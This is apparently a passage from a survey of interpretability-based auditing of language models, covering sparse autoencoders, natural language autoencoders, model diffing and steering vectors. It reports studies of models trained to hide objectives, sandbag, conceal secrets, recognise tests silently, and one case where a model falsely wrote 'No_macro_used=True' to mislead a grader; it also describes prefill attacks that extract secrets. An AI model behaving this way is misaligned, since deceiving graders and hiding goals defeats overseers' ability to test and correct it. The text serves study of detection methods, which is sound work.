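The auditor starts with transcripts in which the model behaved oddly, runs the model on them again, and uses an SAE to list the active features. The list can run to hundreds of entries, many of them for very common things, so the auditor has to rank them. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used this score:

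$$\text{score}=\bar a\,\log\frac{1}{d}$$

Here *ā* is the feature's average strength over the tokens the auditor is studying, and *d* is the share of tokens in a large text corpus on which the feature is active. In an invented example, a feature for polite wording is active on half of all tokens and has an average strength of 4 in the transcript, so it scores 4 × log 2, or about 2.8. A feature for pregnancy has an average strength of 1 but is active on only one token in 10,000, so it scores about 9.2 and ranks higher.

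The auditor then reads texts that activate the top features, or short descriptions that a language model wrote from those texts, and forms a hypothesis. If the pregnancy feature is active in a conversation about exercise, the model may have assumed that the user is a woman. But the feature could also be active because the user mentioned back pain. The auditor therefore has to check the hypothesis another way, such as by changing the prompt, suppressing the feature or searching the training data.

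Auditing is one of the few uses of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that still appeals to people disappointed in them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks that weren't in the detector's training data. An ordinary probe was almost perfect. A detector using a single SAE feature couldn't fit its training examples, and one using about 20 did worse than the probe on new kinds of request.

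The team was still excited about using SAEs to investigate mysterious failures, where an auditor may have no examples to train a probe on. SAE features also helped the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have learned to detect these differences instead of harm. The team thinks it might have found them with simpler methods, given more time.

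### The hidden-objective audit

The best-known test of auditing uses a model that secretly exploits reward-model biases. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the model in March 2025, and Lindsey and colleagues examined it with attribution graphs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes its two-stage training.

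Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on text that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were not, such as a dislike of responses that advise users to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases while hiding that it was doing so.

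To succeed, an auditor has to find the motive behind all these habits, not just notice that the model puts chocolate in every recipe. Marks and colleagues gave the model to other researchers who didn't know what was wrong with it. Amodei cited this exercise when he wrote that several teams had found a planted flaw, some of them using interpretability tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* praises the exercise as a proxy task that measures whether researchers understand what is going on inside a model, and lists extracting a hidden goal among the things SAEs have been useful for.

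Later work at Anthropic makes the SAE's contribution look less impressive. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this task "crucially relied on training data access", and an SAE can provide some of that access indirectly. If the texts researchers read to interpret its features come from the model's training data, they may include the planted documents. In Anthropic's tests, AI agents acting as auditors could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the planted documents.

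The SAE may therefore have helped mainly by finding incriminating documents in the training data. That could still be useful to a company that has the data, but a fair comparison would then be with an ordinary search of the same data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that in practice the incriminating data might be extremely rare, or no specific data might be responsible for the problem.

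### Getting models to reveal secrets

Cywiński and colleagues compared white-box and black-box methods on three kinds of secret. They trained some models to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another model followed instructions hidden in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters, but never revealed the instructions. Each of the remaining models treated the user as a man or as a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model then acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without help from one of the methods.

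In ordinary chats, SAE features and the logit lens both improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original models, which had never learned the secrets. Those readings were useless or misleading, except in the Base64 case, where they helped slightly because the original model could already decode some of the text. The helpful information therefore came from the secrets and not from the conversations alone.

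When the prompt asked for the secret outright, both black-box and white-box methods helped, but black-box methods helped more. Prefill attacks, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, exposed the hidden instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. A variant in which the model writes the user's next message worked about as well, perhaps because the model had learned to keep secrets only when writing as the assistant.

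No method did well at eliciting the secret word when the prompt asked for it directly, because training had strongly suppressed the word in English. Prefill attacks worked better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

The white-box methods did worse on direct questions partly because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, and its activations may then contain no trace of the secret. An auditor who relies on features therefore needs transcripts in which the model acts on what it's hiding. For the gender models, that might be a conversation about clothes, but an auditor who had no idea what the secret was about wouldn't know to start one.

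For an earlier draft, the researchers had trained the word and gender models only on conversations related to their secrets. This biased the models' activations towards the secrets and made it unrealistically easy for white-box methods to find the secret word. The researchers fixed this by adding ten unrelated examples for every relevant one. Studies of other model organisms may have the same flaw if their training data didn't include unrelated examples.

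These results favour black-box methods, but only on models that aren't very good at keeping secrets. Cywiński and colleagues think researchers should check whether this holds for models that keep secrets better. They also concede that a person or a capable AI might uncover the secrets just by talking to the model for longer.

The UK's AI Security Institute got mixed results in an auditing game about sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly on a test. Probes and SAEs helped identify sandbagging, but they were fragile and error-prone. Training a model on the tasks was effective at stopping sandbagging but less effective at detecting it.

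### Translating activations into English

An SAE's features form a fixed dictionary, and someone still has to work out what each feature means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed the natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe activations in ordinary English instead. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the NLA.

An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimizes the average squared error:

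$$L=\mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here *h* is the activation, *z* is a description written by the verbaliser *V*, and *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt to recover *h*. The idea is that the reconstructor can succeed only if the description contains information about the activation. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

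$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{L}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where *h̄* is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 1, an NLA with an error of 0.3 explains 70% of the variance.

At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never been trained to read an activation as a word. The researchers therefore ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise many snippets of text, prompting it to consider what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They train the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to predict the activations from the summaries. After this training, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

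Reinforcement learning then raises the figure to 60–80%. The verbaliser gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. Penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from its initial behaviour helps keep its writing readable.

This process doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and the two models could in principle develop a private code. To check for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

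The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change a model's behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. The model became much more likely to give an odd number.

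This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something the model was using, because the edit didn't mention which number to choose. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public API.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning for the NLA of Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model, took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. A finished NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so running one on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors may at least be able to reuse them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that NLAs still worked on lightly retrained versions of their original models. The reconstructions got noticeably worse only for the largest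 of the study's four models.

### Repeating the audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the hidden-objective audit to test whether NLAs could succeed without the training data that SAEs had needed. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text that didn't include the invented Oxford documents. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and had different tools in different runs. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases in reward models.

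Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time and agents without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them.

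A win rate of 12% may be more useful than it sounds, because a company can run the agent many times. If the runs were independent, ten of them would have a 72% chance of at least one win, compared with 26% at a win rate of 3%. But someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents. The agents limited to first-stage text often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. They did better than the agents with all the data, which expected the problem to come from later training and mostly searched there.

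NLAs helped even the agents that had all the training data. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an outside commentary, therefore overstates the result when it concludes that NLAs have an advantage only when the auditor can't see that data. But the commentary is right that a plain keyword search was the best tool when the agent was looking in the right place.

The researchers also knew things about this model that a real auditor would not know. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases there. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through described individual biases but never the idea behind them. An auditor using that layer might have concluded that the model had some odd behaviors but no hidden motive.

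### Faults in models before release

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety assessments of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to messages written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to study five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model started writing in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

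In the Russian conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that faulty training data had led the model to guess the user's native language, because someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched for such data and found it.

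This is the best published case because it led to a cause that a developer could fix. But the model was obviously answering in the wrong language, and an engineer might have thought to search for mismatched prompts and answers without an NLA.

The researchers also used NLAs to study a fault in which Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its own calculations came to 24. They already suspected that the model had memorised mislabelled maths problems.

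In another case, automated behavioural tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. The researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this, showing that an "ends in 91" feature from the original problem outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output.

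The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone. It would be hard to tell from the transcript alone whether the model had planned to deceive or had only noticed the discrepancy, and the difference could affect how worried a developer should be.

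The Mythos Preview case looks more like deliberate deception. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA described this line as a way to mislead the grader. The macro and the false statement were both visible in the script, so the NLA mainly added evidence about the motive.

In all these cases, people could have spotted the fault from the model's behaviour, and the NLA helped explain it. The explanations could lead to better repairs, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't describe any release decision that depended on them.

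### Suspicions that Claude doesn't mention

Safety tests are less informative when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, because it may behave better than it would in real use. To look for unspoken suspicion in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA at 50 random tokens in each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one of the 50 descriptions indicated it.

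Anthropic reports that in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Claude showed awareness of being tested in 16% of transcripts, though it never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai. It was above 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said it thought it was being tested.

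These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled. If each description had the same independent chance of showing awareness, a 0.6% chance would be enough to flag 26% of transcripts. The researchers say the flagging rule is arbitrary and the figures are useful only for comparisons. Sampling can also miss signs of awareness. In a test that gave Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer, Claude voiced its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them, because the 50 sampled tokens were a small part of a very long response.

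Nobody can observe what Claude really believes, so these measurements can't be compared with a correct answer. The researchers instead checked whether the measurements rose and fell when they should. Making prompts more realistic left measured awareness the same or lower on all 11 tests, though several of the changes were small enough to be noise. Steering the model towards the idea that it was being tested increased measured awareness on all six tests, and steering it away from that idea reduced measured awareness.

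This is what we would expect if the NLA detects Claude's suspicions, but the verbaliser could also be inferring on its own that the text comes from a test. It is a copy of Opus 4.6 and may recognise common test formats. If an activation records only that the text is a chemistry question with four possible answers, the verbaliser might infer that it comes from a test even if the original model hadn't. More realistic prompts would then reduce measured awareness even if the original model's suspicions hadn't changed. The steering experiment doesn't rule this out, because it adds information about testing directly to the activations that the NLA reads.

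Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think such inferences would be a bigger problem if the researchers instead asked Claude afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. Claude could then use the whole conversation to work out the answer, whereas the verbaliser is given only one activation. Claude might also lie. These arguments are reasonable, but asking Claude takes so little effort that it would be worth running both methods on the same transcripts.

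### False statements and missing answers

NLAs often make false claims about the text a model is reading, which anyone can check against the text itself. One description of a couplet about a hungry rabbit included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Another description wrongly listed a particular chronicle as mentioned in a text about Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. They advise auditors to look for repeated themes and confirm them with other methods.

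On tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, although sometimes only slightly. Accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% on one classification task. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same while the reconstructions improved, so a good reconstruction score does little to guarantee that a description is true. Claims about a model's private reasoning are also harder to check than claims about its text.

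*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a related objection, that a description could identify an activation without explaining it, just as a library's shelf number identifies a book without telling you what happens in it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method. Chalnev's descriptions could be used to pick the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

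The style of the descriptions can also mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the prompt they gave Opus 4.5 "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* argues that the NLA's descriptions read like an inner monologue partly because they inherited the style of the summaries Opus 4.5 wrote. If so, auditors shouldn't treat a description that sounds like a thought as evidence that the model was thinking in those terms.

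A better test would use information that researchers know but the text doesn't contain. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 12 models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. NLAs built for the original models named the word at 14–27% of positions. The NLAs can't have copied the word from the transcript, but they might have guessed it from the hints. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that auditors can sometimes do this with models of this kind.

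*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by people whose native languages are on record. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B in 32 different ways what the writer's native language was, giving it either the essay itself or a natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) descriptions of a few activations from the essay. Asking the model about the essay directly is a fair baseline for the NLA, because the descriptions are worth producing only if they reveal something the model wouldn't have said after reading the essay.

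## Comparing two versions of a model from the inside

An auditor with a single model has to search all of its features for the few that matter. The model's developer usually also has the version from before the latest round of training, so they can search only what changed. Researchers call this model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares it to version control in software, which shows programmers the lines that differ between two versions of a program so that they don't have to reread all of it.

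Developers usually build a chatbot by training a base model to predict huge amounts of text, then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that fine-tuning should change only a limited part of the model, because it uses far less computing power, and that those changes may be easier to explain than the whole model. Fine-tuning also often introduces faults such as flattery. However, comparing the two versions won't reveal faults they share.

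### One dictionary for two models

A researcher could train a separate SAE on each version, but nothing would link the entries in one dictionary to those in the other. The crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, learns a single dictionary for both. It reads the activations of the base and chat models on the same text and rebuilds each of them:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}$$

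$$\text{loss}=\lVert h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\rVert^2+\lVert h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

Each feature *j* has one strength *f*<sub>j</sub>, which both models share, and a separate direction *d*<sub>j</sub> for each model. If a model has no use for a feature, its direction should shrink to length zero. Researchers therefore score each feature by comparing the two lengths:

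$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

A score of 1 means only the chat model uses the feature, 0 means only the base model does, and 0.5 means both use it equally. Researchers found a distinct group of features with scores near 1 in early crosscoders and guessed that these were concepts the model had learned during fine-tuning.

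Minder and colleagues showed that the sparsity penalty can produce such features by itself. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, with λ = 1 and *f* fixed at 1. Training then sets the lengths *c* and *b* to minimise (1 − *c*)² + (0.4 − *b*)² + *c* + *b*. The best *c* is 1/2, but the best *b* is 0, because any positive *b* increases the penalty more than it reduces the error. The feature scores 1 and looks new, even though it was already present in the base model at 40% of its strength in the chat model.

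The penalty can also split a shared concept in two. The penalty is exactly the same whether the concept is stored once, with a direction for each model, or twice, as one "chat-only" feature and one "base-only" feature. The researchers found such pairs pointing in the same direction.

To test whether each chat-only feature was really new, they calculated what multiple of its direction best fitted the base model's activations, then divided this by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near zero means the feature is new. They ran more detailed versions of this check on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and most of the 3,176 features that the crosscoder had labelled chat-only failed.

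Their correction drops the penalty on length and instead fixes the number of active features, keeping only the strongest across each batch of texts. The crosscoder no longer pushes weak directions to zero, and storing a concept twice uses up two of the allowed features. Most of the chat-only features this version found were genuine. One responded to requests for harmful instructions, another to false statements by the user, and a third to questions about the model's own feelings.

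Even the corrected crosscoder misses a lot. The researchers fed base-model activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far its predictions moved from its usual ones. Swapping in the chat version of every feature closed 78% of the gap over the first few tokens of a response, but only 59% over whole responses. Swapping in only the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the whole-response gap.

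### The toxic persona

The best-known result from model diffing used an ordinary SAE. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

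To find out what had changed, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on some of GPT-4o's original training text. They put 44 questions that tend to bring out bad behaviour to the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much more active they were after fine-tuning. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Subtracting these features from the fine-tuned models made those models behave better.

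The most powerful of the ten was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get around a chatbot's rules by asking it to play a role. The researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several of the others had to do with sarcasm. The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, that becoming more like a bad one is an easy way to get better at predicting bad advice, and that the model then picks up that character's other habits too.

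The change in the toxic persona feature's activity also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. When the researchers mixed bad examples into good training data, the feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, while the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. The test first detected misbehaviour at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

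This is good evidence that the feature can give an early warning, but the researchers already knew about the fault and had picked the feature by studying misaligned models. They partly tested the harder problem of finding an unknown fault by ranking features on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features ranked in the top 100. An auditor reading that list might well have noticed them, but nobody tested this.

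The misalignment was easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, about 120 examples, the model gave malicious answers only 0.1% of the time. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, lowering the rate to 0.5%. The retraining didn't use the toxic persona feature, so a developer could have found this fix without looking inside the model.

A developer might also have guessed the cause without looking inside the model, because OpenAI's reasoning models, when rewarded for bad answers, occasionally wrote in their reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues say that SAEs helped them find useful hypotheses faster than simpler ways of studying activations, but this is their impression and they didn't time the alternatives. They also call the case relatively straightforward, because the misbehaviour was easy to reproduce and the fine-tuning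 was brief.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four openly available models before and after misaligned fine-tuning and again found features for deception, sarcasm and role-play that gets around safety rules. Steering with single features made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned ones nearly back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination.

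### Subtracting the averages

A much cheaper method needs no dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) runs both versions of a model on 10,000 random web texts and averages the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}\right)$$

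Here *i* is the text, *j* is the token's position and *N* is 10,000. The web texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, so averaging leaves whatever the fine-tuned model adds regardless of the text. The researchers translate this difference into words by inserting it into a prompt and seeing which tokens the model predicts. They also steer the model with it and read the output.

One of their models had been fine-tuned only on lists of numbers generated by another model with a preference for cats, and it had somehow picked up that preference. The average difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty", and steering with it turned a joke about a barista into one about a "cozy cat coffee".

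The researchers tested the method on 33 model organisms, including models with planted false beliefs, models with emergent misalignment and models hiding a secret word. GPT-5 acted as the auditor. With the activation differences and five questions to each version of the model, it identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an auditor with 50 questions and no access to the internals. It described the fine-tuning in detail for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the auditor without access. With the activation differences alone, it identified the general subject 82% of the time.

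The researchers regard these impressive numbers mainly as a warning about the model organisms. All the training examples for one organism have something in common, such as cake baking, so the model can lower its error by representing it whatever the input. In most of the models they checked, removing the average difference made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data but better on ordinary text, as one would expect from overfitting. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text during training weakened the traces so much that the auditors could no longer reliably name even the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few traces or none.

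A method that finds a planted flaw in a narrowly trained model may be detecting the way researchers planted it. A flaw that arose by accident in a company's normal training would probably be much fainter. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. In some of their own models, however, mixing also weakened the false beliefs they were trying to plant, so when it makes a test harder, it isn't always clear whether the test is more realistic or there is just less to find.

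Crosscoders do poorly on these same easy cases. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) that a narrow change affects few activations, and those only slightly, so a crosscoder lowers its total error more by using its capacity for features both models share. They added a loss term that rewards predicting the difference between the two models, and reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that aren't shared. The new version found features that controlled the planted behaviour in ten model organisms.

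That let Delta-Crosscoder match the results of subtracting averages, but with much more computation. Delta-Crosscoder trains on about 200 million tokens, whereas averaging over the first five tokens of 10,000 texts takes 50,000 positions from each model, or 4,000 times fewer. The overall gap in computation is smaller, since the averages also need steering experiments and an AI auditor to interpret them. The crosscoder also produces separate features that researchers can steer one at a time, while subtracting averages gives a single direction that combines all the differences.

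### Models with different designs

Subtraction doesn't work on two models from different companies, because their activations may have different lengths and the same position in the list means different things. A crosscoder can still compare them, since it learns separate directions for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to try this. To stop the crosscoder from favouring shared features, they divided the dictionary into features for model *A*, features for model *B* and a shared set *S*, and allowed each model to use only its own features and the shared ones:

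$$\hat x^{A}=\sum_{i\in A\cup S}f_i\,d_i^{A},\qquad \hat x^{B}=\sum_{i\in B\cup S}f_i\,d_i^{B}$$

One study compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations and reserving 5% of the dictionary for features exclusive to one model. It found a feature in Qwen for agreeing with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it wrote propaganda when the feature was strengthened and gave a more truthful answer when the feature was suppressed. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Steering with either feature had almost no effect on the other model.

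Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences of this kind. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, they found a feature they hadn't known about, which makes the OpenAI model refuse requests on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model cite copyright and refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the text people had asked for.

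Most of the features in the exclusive sets did not match any meaningful difference in behaviour. In tests on artificial data, where the right answers were known, the divided dictionary found more of the real differences than a standard crosscoder but usually also produced more false positives. The results also varied with the random starting point. In three training runs, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend the method for a first screening, followed by other tests.

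*SharedSAE* (2026) later extended the shared dictionary to four model families at once, using versions of Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma. It reports that feature descriptions written for one model also apply to the others. If this works on larger models, auditors could reuse some of their descriptions when a new model comes out.

### Reading the outputs instead

One black-box alternative is to give both models the same prompts and have a language model list how their answers differ. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) compares this with a hybrid method, in which a separate "reader" model processes the answers and an SAE identifies the concepts in them from the reader's activations, not those of the models being compared. The hybrid method found larger differences, such as Grok-4's tendency to clarify ambiguous questions, and using language models alone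 cost two to eight times as much. Much of the saving comes from processing each model's answers with the SAE only once and reusing the results in later comparisons.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the language-model method and found that it did about as well as the hybrid. They gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users and checked the proposed differences on 500 new prompts. The language model's descriptions were more useful to a person. For example, when comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it described the newer one as using more tables, while the hybrid listed more pipe and hyphen characters. Both were right, because the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change Google hadn't documented.

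Neither method detected that a version of Gemma had learned to assume its users were women, because the assumption rarely showed in its answers to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it. More pointed questions might also have revealed it, as they did for Cywiński and colleagues, who knew what to ask about. Sampling can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful on one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time.

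Before choosing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on ordinary web text, list the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised the most at each position, and count how often each token makes the list. A model fine-tuned on cake baking gives "cake" a slightly higher score almost everywhere, even if it never writes the word.

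This count beat the average activation difference on that method's own test. It found more relevant tokens and helped an AI auditor more at every mixture of fine-tuning data and unrelated text, even when there was twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data. On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. The method requires the full list of scores, which a developer always has but outsiders often don't, and both models have to split text into the same tokens.

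White-box tools didn't outperform black-box tools on single models either. In *AuditBench* (2026), they raised an AI auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models with hidden behaviours and made little difference on another, but the best black-box tools did better overall.

On this evidence, examining a model's internals is clearly better than talking to it for finding one narrow, planted trait. Comparing output scores works better still and doesn't require training a dictionary. For differences that show up in ordinary answers, having a language model read those answers is enough. The copyright feature is the best example here of an unexpected discovery from internals, but Jiralerspong and Bricken didn't check whether a language model comparing the two models' answers would have noticed the refusals.

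### Use before release

At least one developer, Anthropic, has used model diffing on a model it was about to release. Jiralerspong and Bricken, the latter an Anthropic employee, report that the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes using it to track how the model came to recognise tests during training. Reading the model's answers alone might have missed some of this, because models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. Wang and colleagues propose an early-warning system for the kind of training OpenAI does, built on features like the toxic persona, but they present it as a direction for research rather than something the company already runs.

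## Steering and monitoring with directions in activation space

Anthropic compared successive versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model had become better at recognising tests. The comparison did not show whether this changed the model's behaviour, so researchers had to weaken the recognition with steering vectors and see what the model did. Steering vectors push activations along a direction, whereas probes only measure how far activations already point along one.

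### Calculating a steering vector and a probe

To find a steering vector, a researcher collects two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, records the model's activations at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

$$v=\bar h_{+}-\bar h_{-},\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here *h̄*<sub>+</sub> is the average activation on prompts with the concept and *h̄*<sub>−</sub> is the average on prompts without it. While the model runs, the researcher replaces each activation *h* with *h′*. A positive strength α adds the concept and a negative one removes it.

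Suppose activations had only two entries. Two prompts about a test give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two prompts about ordinary use give (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between these averages, (3, 1). If a new prompt gives (4, 3), subtracting the vector once leaves (1, 2), the same activation as one of the ordinary prompts.

A single pair of prompts can be enough to compute the vector, but the vector then also captures any other difference between the two prompts. Averaging over many pairs removes differences that vary from pair to pair, but not those that all the pairs share, such as test prompts always being more formal.

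Steering with an SAE feature is nearly the same operation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, fix one feature at a chosen strength α, rebuild the activation from the dictionary, and add back the error that the SAE originally made. Most of the terms cancel:

$$x'=x+(\alpha-f_j)\,d_j$$

The SAE supplies the direction *d*<sub>j</sub> and the feature's current strength *f*<sub>j</sub>. Steering leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so whether SAE steering works better than simple steering depends mostly on which method finds the better direction.

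A linear probe turns an activation into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training looks for the direction *w* and the offset *b* that best separate labelled examples. At each step, it compares the probability *p*<sub>i</sub> for each example with the label *y*<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 for a test and 0 for ordinary use, and corrects in proportion to the error:

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\sum_i(y_i-p_i)\,h_i,\qquad b\leftarrow b+\eta\sum_i(y_i-p_i)$$

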